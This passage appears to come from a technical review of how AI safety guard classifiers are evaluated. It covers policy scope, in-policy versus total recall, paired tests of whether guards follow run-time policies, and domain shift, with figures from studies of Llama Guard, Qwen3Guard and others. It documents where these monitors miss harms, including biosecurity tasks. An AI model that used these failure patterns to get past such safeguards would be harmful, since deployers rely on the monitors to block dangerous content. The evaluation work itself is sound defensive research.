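When a policy is vague, the tester can ask the developer for a ruling and publish the answer. The labelling instructions for the training data are also good evidence, if the developer has released them. When the threshold is hidden, the tester can use the default setting and state that the policy doesn't define the boundary. The tester should mark items that remain doubtful as "unclear".

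The guard's own verdicts are the one kind of evidence to avoid when deciding whether its policy covers an item. If a tester assumes that the policy covers whatever the guard flags and excludes whatever the guard passes, every guard has perfect in-policy recall.

### Labelling the items

Scope labelling works best in this order:

1. Save a dated copy of the policy, and write down any extra rules needed to apply it, before running the guard.
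2. Have at least two annotators label every item separately, without seeing the guard's verdicts.
3. Calculate their agreement.
4. Have a third annotator settle the disagreements, leaving an item as "unclear" if the policy supports both readings.

Annotators who can see the verdicts may be tempted to excuse a miss by calling the item out-of-policy. Each item gets one of four labels, illustrated here with Bielik Guard's policy:

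| Label | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| In-policy harmful | A stated rule makes the item unsafe | Instructions for committing fraud |
| In-policy benign | The item belongs to a covered subject, or is ordinary harmless text, and breaks no rule | A question about how to recognise fraud |
| Out-of-policy | The item may be harmful, but no rule covers that harm | A false claim about a vaccine |
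| Unclear | The policy supports more than one reading | An insult aimed at a neighbour |

The policy is unclear about whether it covers the insult, because the category is called "Hate/Aggression" but its definition covers only attacks on groups based on race, religion, gender, sexual orientation or nationality.

These labels should supplement the benchmark's own labels rather than replace them. An item can be benign according to the benchmark and harmful under the guard's policy, or the reverse. When *CourtGuard* (2026) re-judged WildGuard's items under another policy, some labels changed. The paper attributes part of this to borderline cases where the two taxonomies and their thresholds differ, so a changed label doesn't necessarily mean the original annotators made a mistake.

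Raw agreement can make scope labels look more reliable than they are. Suppose two annotators each mark 80% of the harmful items as covered and agree on 85% of them. Chance alone would give 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% agreement, so Cohen's kappa is (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.53, only moderate. It also helps to calculate the final results twice, counting the unclear items as covered the first time and as not covered the second. If the ranking of the guards changes, the policies are too vague to support a ranking.

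The main drawback is that every guard needs its own set of labels, so five guards, 1,000 items and two annotators require 10,000 judgements. Testers can save time by mapping whole benchmark categories to each policy, but a policy that seems to cover a category often doesn't cover every item in it.

### Splitting recall into two parts

Let c be the share of the benchmark's harmful items that the guard's policy covers. If R_in is the recall on those items and R_out the recall on the rest, total recall is

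R = c × R_in + (1 − c) × R_out.

Two invented guards show why the parts matter:

| | Guard A | Guard B |
|---|---|---|
| c | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| R_in | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| R_out | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| In-policy items caught, per 1,000 harmful items | 540 of 600 | 665 of 950 |
| Out-of-policy items caught | 40 of 400 | 5 of 50 |
| R | 0.58 | 0.67 |

Guard A is 20 points better at the job its developer describes, but guard B catches 90 more harmful items. Both rankings are correct. The value of c depends as much on the test as on the guard. If guard B's numbers stayed the same, guard A would have higher total recall on any test where its policy covered more than about 71% of the harmful items.

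A guard doesn't always deserve credit for flagging out-of-policy harms. Guard A's 40 flags on such items raise its total recall, but they are false positives under its own policy. To train Llama Guard to avoid such flags, Inan and colleagues removed the violated categories from the prompt in some training examples and changed the correct answer to "safe". A guard that learned this perfectly would have an R_out of zero.

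In practice R_out can be much higher. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) tested guards on a policy with an added clause that makes it a violation for an assistant to agree to help with a harmful request, even if the response contains nothing else harmful. Llama Guard 3 and Beaver had been trained only on categories of harmful content. On one dataset, their recall was about 12 points lower for the new clause than for the clauses they had been trained on. WildGuard, whose training covered the new clause, had a recall of 0.91.

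A language model labeled the items by applying the written policy, but its labels agreed well with the dataset's human labels (kappa 0.84). The gap may be modest because the new clause involves the same kinds of harmful request that the guards already recognized. A harm involving an unfamiliar subject could easily produce a wider gap.

### On-policy and off-policy scoring

Inan and colleagues described this problem in 2023, when they compared Llama Guard with moderation services built on other taxonomies. They call a test off-policy when its categories and guidelines differ from the guard's own. They didn't think matching the categories by hand was a good solution, because some categories have no counterpart and two policies with identical categories can still set different thresholds for a violation. They used three other methods instead.

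For an overall verdict, they took the highest score that a guard gave to any of its own categories:

ŷ = max(ŷ₁, ŷ₂, …, ŷₙ).

A high score in any category counts as a detection, even if it's the wrong category. This suits a system that blocks everything flagged, but it gives a guard full credit for flagging an item for the wrong reason.

Inan and colleagues scored Llama Guard on one category at a time using "1-vs-all". The guard's prompt contained only the target category, and harmful items from every other category counted as negatives. The rival services couldn't change their categories, so they were scored with "1-vs-benign", which drops the other harmful items. Inan and colleagues warn that this can overstate performance, because the dropped items are often the hardest to distinguish from the target category.

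The rivals therefore had the easier test, but some still did very badly. On prompts about guns and illegal weapons, the OpenAI moderation service had an AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve) of 0.035, compared with Llama Guard's 0.798. Random scoring would get about 0.02, judging by the number of weapons prompts in the full dataset. OpenAI's service had no category for illegal weapons at the time, so its low score mostly reflects the scope of its policy.

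The overall scores show the same pattern, but less strongly. Llama Guard's AUPRC was 0.945 on prompts from its developers' own test, against 0.764 for OpenAI's service. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, OpenAI's service was slightly ahead, at 0.856 to 0.847. Policy fit could explain why each guard did better on its own developer's test, but Llama Guard also benefited from being tested on a random quarter held out from the same labelled collection that supplied its training data.

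### Separate labels for each guard

Wróbel and colleagues went further by relabelling the items for each guard in the comparison mentioned earlier, which used a random sample of 3,000 user prompts and ran every guard at its default threshold. Two annotators judged every prompt that at least one guard had flagged, and a third resolved disagreements. They applied each guard's taxonomy separately, so a flag counted as correct only if the prompt was unsafe by that guard's own definitions. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

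| Guard | Prompts flagged | Correct under its own policy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik Guard 0.1B v1.1 | 85 | 66 | 77.7% |
| Bielik Guard 0.5B v1.1 | 89 | 67 | 75.3% |
| Bielik Guard 0.1B v1.0 | 110 | 74 | 67.3% |
| HerBERT-PL-Guard | 206 | 65 | 31.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 323 | 44 | 13.6% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 581 | 66 | 11.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 537 | 42 | 7.8% |

Bielik Guard 0.1B v1.1, HerBERT-PL-Guard and Qwen3Guard made almost the same number of correct flags. Their precision differs because they raised 19, 141 and 515 false alarms, respectively. Wróbel and colleagues conclude that the low precision of the multilingual guards reflects genuine miscalibration on Polish text. The design supports this because false alarms were judged under each guard's own definitions, so a mismatch with another taxonomy can't explain them.

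But the comparison still isn't entirely like for like. Under a broader policy, more of the same prompts count as harmful, which raises precision even at the same recall and false-positive rate. A guard with a recall of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 1% has a precision of 45% if its policy covers 1% of prompts, and 71% if it covers 3%. The annotators also had to apply Llama Guard's definitions, which describe responses, to users' prompts. Wróbel and colleagues, who developed Bielik Guard, ran the comparison themselves. They don't report how often the annotators agreed or whether the annotators knew which guard had flagged each prompt.

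The larger gap is that recall is unknown, because nobody labelled the prompts that every guard had passed. The 66 correct flags could be nearly all of the prompts that Bielik Guard should have caught, or half of them. The annotators' labels could still give an upper limit on recall for each policy, which is the share of its known violations that the guard flagged.

A random sample of the unflagged prompts would help, but it would need to be large. Suppose 2,000 prompts had no flags and annotators found nothing harmful in a sample of 300. Up to about 1% of the 2,000, or 20 prompts, could still be harmful. With 66 correct flags, recall could then be anywhere from 77% to 100%.

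The published false-positive rates also need correcting. Wróbel and colleagues divided false alarms by all 3,000 prompts instead of the usual denominator, the number of benign prompts. Few of the prompts were harmful, so the correction is probably small.

### Reducing every taxonomy to one decision

Most comparisons use a simpler method. They take the benchmark's labels as the standard for which items are harmful, run each guard with its own categories, and count any flag as "unsafe". Wróbel and colleagues list the developers of Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard among those who do this. ShieldGemma's developers predict according to the benchmark's categories on some tests and use the highest score across their own harm types on others.

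The binary method takes little work and scores every guard against the same labels. It measures total recall under the benchmark's policy, which is useful if that policy resembles the one a deployer needs. But it combines c, R_in and R_out in a single number, so readers can't tell whether a low-scoring guard has a narrow policy or applies a broad one badly.

### Qwen3Guard's controversial items

Even when two policies cover the same subjects, one may be stricter. Qwen3Guard's developers built this into their guard with the "controversial" label, for content whose harmfulness depends on context or is open to disagreement. These are the 8-billion-parameter model's F1 scores on English prompts, multiplied by 100, with the label counted as unsafe (strict) or safe (loose):

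| Benchmark | Strict | Loose | Strict minus loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 | +15.4 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 | +3.6 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 | +3.3 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 | +2.1 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 | +1.5 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 | −12.5 |
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 | −13.9 |

The Qwen team says Aegis follows a stricter policy than OpenAI Moderation and ToxicChat, so a guard with one fixed boundary can't suit all three. A 4-billion-parameter version that the team trained without the "controversial" label scored 86.1 on Aegis and 71.1 on ToxicChat. An early version with the label scored 90.9 on Aegis in strict mode and 80.9 on ToxicChat in loose mode.

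The modes differ much less on responses, where the largest gap on the English benchmarks is 6.3 points. The Qwen team suggests that benchmark authors disagree more about prompts than about responses. Some allow a borderline prompt because the assistant may answer it safely, while others want to block it before it reaches the assistant.

*FlexGuard* (2026), which presents a competing guard, found a similar sensitivity to label strictness on its own benchmark. Qwen3Guard's performance on prompts fell by 19.2% when the labels changed from strict to loose. A guard's score can therefore fall substantially even when its policy covers the same subjects.

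When labelling scope, the tester should therefore choose the mode before seeing the results, based on the policy the deployer intends to enforce.

### Should out-of-policy misses count?

Developers can reasonably object when a test marks their guard wrong for missing a harm it never claimed to detect. Meta's model card, *Llama Guard 3 8B*, notes that each guard is built on its own policy and should do better on tests aligned with it. A score that mixes covered and uncovered items is also a poor guide to what needs fixing. If the guard misses covered items, its developer can improve the training or the threshold. A guard trained to ignore uncovered subjects is working as intended, so if its policy is too narrow, someone has to decide whether to broaden it.

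The opposing argument is that, for a service using the guard, a harmful request that gets through has the same consequences whether or not the model card mentioned that harm. A deployer who sees only in-policy recall may think the service is far better protected than it is.

A biology test from August 2026 supports the second view. Mistral had just released Shieldstral, which *Introducing Shieldstral* (Mistral, 2026) describes as a classifier that takes plain-language policies at run time. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* reports testing Shieldstral and five other guards on 33 biology tasks written to pose a biosecurity risk and 40 routine research tasks.

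Llama Guard 4 caught 76% of the risky tasks but blocked 55% of the routine ones, while Nemotron caught 9% and blocked 12%. LatchBio concedes that the tasks were unlike what some of the guards had been trained on, and that only Llama Guard 4's taxonomy names biological weapons. It argues that safety classifiers should still face every kind of threat, because biological weapons are a central concern for many AI developers.

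Policy scope explains only part of this failure. LatchBio gave Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard a written biosecurity policy that covered the risky tasks, yet gpt-oss-safeguard caught only 8 of the 33. Shieldstral caught only 24% even at its most aggressive threshold, and on average gave the routine tasks higher risk scores than the risky ones. Qwen3Guard's policy also covers the manufacture of weapons, which on an ordinary reading includes biological ones. The argument that this harm fell outside a guard's declared policy is therefore strongest for WildGuard and Nemotron.

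Llama Guard 4's result also shows the weakness of counting a flag in any category as a detection. Its weapons category, the one written for this harm, fired 34 times on routine research and only three times on the risky tasks, counting repeated runs. It flagged most of the risky tasks it caught as code interpreter abuse, apparently because they contained scripts or data files. Recall is 76% if any flag counts, but would be close to zero if only the weapons category did.

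The test has only 73 tasks, too few to support the claim in its title. The 21-point difference between Llama Guard 4's flag rates on risky and routine tasks has a standard error of about 11 points. LatchBio also tested the guards alone, without the other safeguards that a real service might have. Still, the results suggest that a deployer should not be satisfied with a note about scope.

*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) gives a less extreme example. OpenAI's moderation service blocked only 46% of harmful medical queries, while small versions of Llama Guard and ShieldGemma each blocked over 98%. The paper suggests that OpenAI's training data didn't adequately cover well-disguised medical harms. Some of the queries may also have fallen outside its policy, but a medical service would still have had to handle the 54% that weren't blocked. The number of categories in each policy wouldn't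 have predicted the result, since ShieldGemma has four and OpenAI's service has 13.

Some harms fall outside every policy. Egal and Taskin found no category in any of the 17 taxonomies for a child who mentions, in passing, that someone is hurting them. The taxonomies cover child abuse only as content that a model shouldn't produce or a user shouldn't request. If testers count only what guards claim to detect, they won't measure how guards handle these disclosures. But adding them to a recall test would also be a problem, because guards flag messages so that software can block them, and blocking a child's disclosure could make the situation worse.

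### Two different numbers

In-policy recall is the share of harmful items covered by a guard's declared policy that the guard catches, so it is the better measure for comparing classifiers or deciding what to improve. Deployers need total recall, which is the share of a chosen set of harms that the guard catches, whether or not its policy covers them. That set should come from the deployer's own list of harms, because a benchmark's list may omit the same harms as the guard's policy.

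Meta's figures for Llama Guard 4 are of the first kind. On an internal test of responses, Meta reports a recall of 69% and a false-positive rate of 11%, apparently for English text, averaged over 13 of the guard's own categories. A deployer who also worries about other harms can't derive total recall from these figures without knowing c and R_out for their own list.

In-policy recall can help deployers too, especially if they combine guards. Suppose a deployer adds a specialist guard to guard A from the earlier example, and the specialist catches 70% of the 400 harmful items that guard A's policy doesn't cover. Together they catch at least 540 + 280 = 820 of the 1,000 harmful items, compared with guard B's 670. A deployer who looked only at guard A's low total recall could have missed how useful it could be in that combination. The combination would also raise a false alarm on every benign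 item that either guard flags.

### How a narrow policy can flatter a guard

Developers who report only in-policy recall can raise it by narrowing the policy. Suppose a guard's policy covers all 1,000 harmful items in a test, and the guard catches 600 of them, including 30 of the 300 in one difficult category. Removing that category from the policy raises in-policy recall from 60% to 570 / 700 = 81%, although the guard's verdicts haven't changed and total recall is still 60%. Removing every missed item from the policy would raise in-policy recall to 100%.

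A dated policy stops a developer from narrowing the claims after seeing the results, but not from choosing easy harms at the start. Publishing c beside R_in helps more, because readers can see that the 81% applies to only 70% of the harmful items.

Developers can get a similar advantage by choosing a test that fits their own policy better than their rivals'. The Qwen team's comparison on Chinese prompts averages three test sets, including an internal one on politically sensitive topics. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard scored 88.6 on the internal set in strict mode. Llama Guard 3, whose closest categories cover defamation and false information about elections, scored 19.8. The strongest rival overall, PolyGuard-Qwen-7B, scored 48.3.

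Over all three sets, Qwen3Guard leads PolyGuard by 85.1 to 68.4 when scored in its better mode on each set. Without the internal political set, the lead shrinks from 16.7 points to 4.9. If Qwen3Guard must also stay in strict mode, it trails slightly, 78.0 to 78.5. That set is relevant to services that need to detect political falsehoods in Chinese, but most of the published lead comes from this one harm, which the rival guards may never have claimed to cover.

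## Does a guard follow a policy that it is given at run time?

A guard that reads a written policy at run time can solve the scope problem only if its verdict depends on the policy's text. The deployer writes a rule for every harm that matters to the service, so that every harmful item in the test is in-policy. But a guard can accept a policy, answer in the right format, and still classify items by the categories it learned in training.

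An ordinary accuracy test rarely shows whether a guard follows the policy it is given at run time, because most written policies prohibit the same things that developers train guards to flag. A low score doesn't show this either. gpt-oss-safeguard missed most of LatchBio's risky biology tasks, possibly because it didn't apply the written policy or because it didn't recognise the biology.

### Changing the policy and keeping the content

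A paired test gives the guard the same content under two policies that require opposite verdicts. The guard gets credit only if both verdicts are right. Suppose a strict policy bans gambling, swearing, alcohol and horror films, and a permissive one allows them all. The guard in this invented example ignores both policies and flags whatever looks risky to it:

| Content | Strict policy (should flag) | Permissive policy (should pass) | Correct verdicts | Pair correct |
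|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting tips | Flags | Flags | 1 of 2 | No |
| A joke with swearing | Flags | Flags | 1 of 2 | No |
| A wine recommendation | Passes | Passes | 1 of 2 | No |
| The plot of a horror film | Passes | Passes | 1 of 2 | No |

When two policies require opposite verdicts on the same item, a guard that ignores the policy gives the same verdict twice and is wrong once. Its accuracy is therefore 50%, and its paired score, the share of pairs with both verdicts right, is zero, whichever items it flags. If it flags everything, its F1 is still 0.67. Guessing each verdict at random would get a quarter of the pairs right, so a paired score far below 25% usually means that the guard gives the same answer under both policies.

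If every item belongs to exactly one pair and accuracy a is at least 50%, the paired score is between 2a − 1 and a. It is lowest when every error is in a different pair, and highest when each wrong pair contains two errors. A guard with 90% accuracy therefore gets both items right in at least 80% of pairs, but at 60% accuracy the paired score could be anywhere from 20% to 60%.

The test also needs some policy changes that shouldn't alter the verdict, such as reordering the rules or adding an irrelevant one. A guard that changes its verdict whenever the policy text changes isn't following the policy either.

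### PolicyShiftBench

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied this scoring rule to images in *PolicyShiftGuard*. Their benchmark, PolicyShiftBench, has 2,000 items built from 265 images and 28 policies. Each item combines an image with seven policies, one for each risk category, and the image is unsafe if any of them blocks it. Three vision-language models recorded facts about each image, such as nudity or a medical setting, and a majority vote settled disagreements. Code then applied each policy's rules to those facts, so a medical policy can allow an image that a family policy blocks.

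The paired score groups items by image and risk category. For each group, it takes the share of opposite-label pairs in which both verdicts are right, then averages over the groups. These are some of the results, averaged over the benchmark's two halves:

| Model | Accuracy | F1 | Paired score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4 | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 52.2 | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-7B | 51.6 | 57.9 | 10.5 |
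| GPT-5.4 | 67.8 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 74.2 | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1 | 76.9 | 72.1 |

GuardReasoner-VL-3B and GPT-5.4 have similar F1 scores, but GPT-5.4 gets far more pairs right. GuardReasoner-VL-3B would probably get a higher F1 score by blocking every image.

PolicyShiftGuard is Song and colleagues' own guard. They trained it on matched pairs with a loss that penalises the model unless its "unsafe" score is higher under the blocking policy than under the permitting one:

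L = max(0, m − [s(blocking) − s(permitting)]),

where s is the score and m the required margin. Without this term, the 7-billion-parameter version's F1 fell from 76.9 to 59.2, even though it still trained on the same kind of examples.

One half of the benchmark uses 16 policies from the families used in training, and the other uses 12 held-out policies in the same seven risk categories. PolicyShiftGuard-7B's accuracy was 86.3% on the familiar policies and 69.9% on the held-out ones, though its paired score fell only from 73.8 to 70.4. The 3-billion-parameter version's paired score fell from 79.0 to 50.5. GPT-5.4 and Gemini did better on the held-out half, while most other general-purpose models did worse, so it's hard to say how much of the decline occurred because that half is harder.

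### SafeEditBench

Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) varied both the content and the policy in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*. Their SafeEditBench has 62 pairs of images, each an unsafe image and an edited copy without the harmful detail. A weapon might become a camera, for instance. Human annotators labelled the images under five policies, from L1, under which every image is safe, to L5, under which 59% are unsafe.

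Two guards failed in opposite ways. QwenGuard-7B passed only 16% of the images under L1, although the right answer was to pass all of them. Llama Guard passed every image under L1 but had an F1 of zero under L5. Each seems to have kept its own habits whatever the policy said. (Some of QwenGuard's flags may be defensible, because the text of L1 still makes an exception for incitement to violence and targeted harassment.)

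QwenGuard-7B scored 32.8 overall, compared with 48.7 for the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On the benchmark associated with its own training data, QwenGuard led by 84.6 to 57.1. Piao and colleagues calculate F1 separately for each policy (accuracy for L1) and then combine the results. They do not score the same image under different policies as a pair, so a guard can still gain points on policies that happen to match its usual behavior.

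### The audit of compliance detectors

A simple paired test has a loophole. If one policy always says "may" and the other "must not", a guard can pass by looking for prohibitions without connecting the rule to the content. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, closed it by crossing two rules with two scenarios. One of their examples concerns the limits below which a bank may run simplified checks on a dormant account:

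| Rule | Retail account with $2,500 | Institutional account with $2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of $1,000 retail, $5,000 institutional | Violation | Compliant |
| Limits of $5,000 retail, $1,000 institutional | Compliant | Violation |

In each set of four cases, every rule and every scenario appears once with each label, so neither alone predicts the answer. A detector gets credit for a set only if all four verdicts are right, which random guessing would achieve 6.25% of the time. The full test has 200 sets from eight areas of regulation.

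LPG, a 4-billion-parameter guard designed to read custom policies, got 1.0% of the sets right. Its AUROC was 0.535, barely above chance. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard also scored close to chance, but they never received the rule, so their results don't show whether they would follow one.

Sadhu and colleagues then looked at LPG more closely, using 200 violations from the same test. They put each violated rule in a list with four irrelevant ones, and LPG flagged 182 of the 200 cases. They changed the list and counted how many of those 182 verdicts flipped to safe:

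| Change to the policy list | Should the verdict flip? | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the violated rule with its permissive counterpart | Yes | 7.1% |
| Remove the violated rule | Yes | 44.5% |
| Add more irrelevant rules | No | 2.7% |

The 7.1% is 13 of the 182 cases, so LPG still flagged at least 169 of the 200 cases after the replacement made them compliant. That is a false-positive rate of at least 84.5%, which makes its 91% recall on the original violations of little value.

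Removing the rule flipped about six times as many verdicts as replacing it. LPG's verdicts seem to depend much more on whether the list contains a rule on the right subject than on what that rule allows. LPG also gave the violated rule's correct position in the list 91–95% of the time, so a correct citation is poor evidence that a guard has applied the rule.

The 7.1% figure may understate how much LPG uses the policy, though. The "permissive counterpart" contains almost the same words with the limits swapped, so LPG had to find the right limit and compare two numbers. A guard could use the policy and still get that wrong. A plain sentence allowing the conduct might have flipped many more verdicts.

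Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model, got none of the sets right when it had to answer with a single token. When it could reason step by step, it got 74.4% right on a sample of 40 sets (95% interval 58.9% to 85.4%). Those figures fit 29 correct out of 39, so one set probably dropped out. The test is therefore solvable, but the sample is small, and reasoning step by step takes much more computing time.

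### Guards that receive a policy but keep their own categories

Testers sometimes put a custom policy into the prompt of a guard that wasn't built to use one. *AdaGuard* did this with Qwen3Guard on DynaBench, a set of 543 conversations with user-defined rules. The 8-billion-parameter version flagged 6 of the 267 violations and had no false alarms. Its accuracy was 51.9%, about one point higher than if it had passed everything. Qwen3Guard keeps its fixed categories, so the result mainly reflects the scope of those categories. The paper mentions the fixed categories only in an appendix, so someone who saw just the main results table could think Qwen3Guard had tried to follow the rules and failed.

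Further training can change how well a guard follows a policy given at run time. The AdaGuard models start from Qwen3Guard's weights. The 8-billion-parameter version flagged 75% of the DynaBench violations, with a false-positive rate of about 21%. Its training data included "policy counterfactuals", which change a permission, threshold or exception in the policy but keep the recorded interaction the same.

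The paper reports accuracy and F1 but not how often a guard got both examples in a pair right. AdaGuard-8B was 89.5% accurate on the project's own test of 1,000 examples. If those examples formed 500 pairs, it would have got both right in at least 79% of them. DynaGuard-8B, with 64.1% accuracy, could have done so in 28% to 64%. The test also contains other kinds of variation, so these figures are only a rough guide.

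### Augmented policy training

Liu, Baldini and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training*, asked whether training a guard makes it worse at using new policies. They compared five guards with the general-purpose models behind them or closely related ones, and gave each model the relevant policy in its prompt. Aegis 2.0 represented a familiar policy. FinancialRisk, which covers harms such as financial misconduct and leaking confidential information, represented an unfamiliar one. The table shows F1:

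| Guard | Guard, Aegis 2.0 | Guard, FinancialRisk | General model, FinancialRisk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3-1B | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Granite-Guardian-8B | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

The general model did better in four of the five comparisons. Liu and colleagues attribute this to guards overfitting their training policies. The comparison within FinancialRisk is better evidence for this than the drop from Aegis to FinancialRisk, because the two datasets differ in more than their policies. Llama-Guard-3-8B and its general counterpart had almost the same precision (0.80 and 0.79), but their recall was 0.55 and 0.83, a gap that a more cautious threshold can't explain. The paper's introduction mentions a drop of more than 24 points between familiar and unfamiliar policies,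 but the largest drop in these results is 19 points.

The proposed remedy, augmented policy training, changes the policies in the training data. One method deletes between one and five categories at random. The other uses a language model to edit or add rules so that a previously safe prompt becomes unsafe. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way had an F1 of 0.83 on FinancialRisk, up from 0.71 after ordinary training on Aegis 2.0. Duplicating the training data instead gave 0.67. But a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained with augmented policies scored 0.80, slightly below the untrained model's 0.81.

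None of these policy changes switches a prompt's label from unsafe to safe. The deletion method always leaves at least one violated category in place, and the editing method only makes policies stricter. With editing alone, the Llama model flagged every prompt. The combined method avoided that, but Liu and colleagues didn't test paired flips, so it's unclear whether their guards would respond to a more permissive rule. The original Llama Guard's training did include label changes from unsafe to safe.

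### What makes a policy unseen

Papers use "unseen policy" for several different changes, and success with one is weak evidence about the others.

| What is new | What the guard has to do | Example result |
|---|---|---|
| Wording or order | Keep the same verdict | LPG's verdict stayed the same in 92.5% of cases after a reordering |
| Threshold or exception | Change its verdict on familiar content | PolicyShiftGuard-7B's paired score was 70.4 on held-out policies |
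| Category | Find a harm that it hasn't learned to flag | Seven models missed 75% of misleading-information prompts on average, but 3% of those about illegal activity |
| Domain | Apply rules to an unfamiliar subject | Four of five guards did worse than a general model on FinancialRisk |

The category figures come from Liu and colleagues, who found more misses in the categories that differed most from the training policy. A new domain often brings new categories too, so a low score in finance could mean that the guard didn't apply the rule or that it couldn't interpret the financial content.

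*DynaGuard* (2025) used instructions from IFEval, a benchmark of whether models follow directions, as rules, so a violation needn't involve any harm. DynaGuard-8B caught 67.7% of the violations, with a false-positive rate of 13.9%. Detecting harm in general can't explain that result. But if the conversation also contained the instruction, the guard could have learned the rule from there instead of from the policy.

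### Where the evidence disagrees

Published results conflict most clearly on what happens when a tester removes the policy. *LPG* (2026), the paper that introduced the LPG guard, tested this on Qwen3-4B, with and without step-by-step reasoning, and on DynaGuard-8B. Accuracy fell by 12 to 20 points and F1 dropped below 6%, because the models passed almost everything. Sadhu and colleagues found that LPG itself did better without a policy on DynaBench, with an AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.681 when it had the correct policy. They suggest that the policy pushed part of the conversation out of LPG's limited input.

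The different metrics may explain some of the conflict. A guard that passes nearly everything when it is given no policy has a very low F1, but it can still rank violations above compliant items.

DynaBench may also be a poor test of policy following. Sadhu and colleagues trained a simple word-based classifier on part of its test set, and it reached an AUROC of 0.982 on the rest without seeing any policies. But the same kind of classifier did little better than chance when they trained it on DynaBench's separate training data. Word patterns in the test set can therefore predict the labels without the policies, but a guard that has never seen the test items may be unable to use those patterns.

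*SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark of 1,000 conversations and 61,699 rules, has the opposite weakness. Sadhu and colleagues could predict its labels from the rule alone, with a score of at least 0.90, but not from the conversation alone. On matched pairs with opposite labels, the word-based features predicted the labels no better than chance. This is a good reason to report results on such pairs separately, even when a benchmark supplies a different policy with every item.

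Results also differ on whether reasoning helps. When *LPG*'s developers removed only the violated rule from the policy, Qwen3-4B correctly changed its verdict in 64% of cases, or 82% with step-by-step reasoning. DynaGuard-8B did so in 36%. On PolicyShiftBench, reasoning raised the paired score of an untrained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 from 4.4 to 17.8, though each verdict took about 20 seconds instead of 0.09. But versions of PolicyShiftGuard trained to reason did worse than those trained to give short answers. The 7-billion-parameter version's F1 was 64.6 with reasoning and 76.9 without. The reasoning versions also used a different training method, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. Reasoning probably helps most when a model hasn't already trained on policy changes like those in the test.

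Specialised training seems to make a guard worse at following a policy given at run time if it uses one fixed policy, and better if the policies vary. However, the strongest evidence for the improvement comes from developers testing their own guards. AdaGuard-8B scores 89.5% on AdaGuard's test, against 64.1% for DynaGuard-8B, but DynaGuard-8B leads by 80.1% to 76.8% on DynaBench, which its own developers built.

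Deployers whose rules rarely change can instead use a written policy to generate training examples, then train a filter that no longer needs the policy at run time. Fatehkia, Altinisik and colleagues (2025) do this in *PAM* and report that their filter runs 5 to 100 times faster than guards that read and reason about a policy. However, a new rule requires new training data, and testers again have to check whether each item falls within the policy that the filter learned.

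## Why do results differ between domains?

A domain is a subject area, language, source or type of interaction with its own kinds of harmful and benign items. A guard can score well in one domain, such as chatbot prompts, and badly in another, such as legal questions or an agent's actions, even with the same policy, threshold and harness. Two domains usually differ in several ways at once, so the scores alone don't show which difference affects them.

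### Six things that can change

| What differs between domains | A test that changes only this |
|---|---|
| What counts as harmful | The same items, labelled under two policies |
| The benign items | The same harmful items with two sets of benign ones |
| Language | The same items in two languages, with checked translations |
| Source | Real and generated items on one subject, labelled by the same rules |
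| Prompt or response | The same exchanges, with and without the response |
| One message or a whole agent trace | The same action, alone and with everything that came before it |

(A trace is the record of an agent's messages and its use of tools.)

Few published comparisons are this clean. HiveTraceGuard-Pro's higher recall on Russian than on English injection attacks, for example, may partly reflect memorisation.

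Górski and colleagues tested the effect of style. Of the 1,725 Polish prompts in PolyGuardPrompts-PL, 810 wrap the request in a role-play or fictional scenario and 915 are plain. The share of harmful prompts is similar in both groups, at 42.1% and 45.1%. Baszta's F1 was 0.570 on the plain prompts and 0.551 on the wrapped ones, while Sójka's fell from 0.512 to 0.425, mostly because it missed more harmful prompts. A likely reason for Baszta's smaller drop is that its training data included synthetic commands in a similar style. However, the interval for the difference between the two drops runs from −0.4 to 14.1 points, which includes zero, and the two groups of prompts may also contain different requests.

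### Poly-Guard: eight domains built from written rules

The widest comparison across subjects comes from Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*. They built more than 100,000 test items from over 150 published policies, such as social media platforms' rules, employers' codes of conduct and bar associations' guidance for lawyers. The general procedure has five steps:

1. A software agent finds the policies online and extracts their text.
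2. A language model turns the text into rules that each prohibit one thing, merges duplicates and groups the rest. This gave over 1,000 rules in more than 400 risk categories.
3. Language models with weak safety training write items that break each rule.
4. A model edits each harmful item as little as possible so that its purpose becomes safe, such as education or prevention.
5. Further prompts turn the items into questions, instructions and conversations.

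Kang and colleagues ran 19 guards on the results. The table shows F1, multiplied by 100, for six of the guards. Where the paper divides a domain into parts, the score is the mean of the parts.

| Domain | Granite Guardian 3B | WildGuard | LLM Guard | Aegis Defensive | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | 71.2 | 75.4 | 77.2 | 73.8 | 55.4 | 64.2 |
| General regulation | 73.1 | 61.5 | 62.7 | 63.9 | 56.1 | 5.7 |
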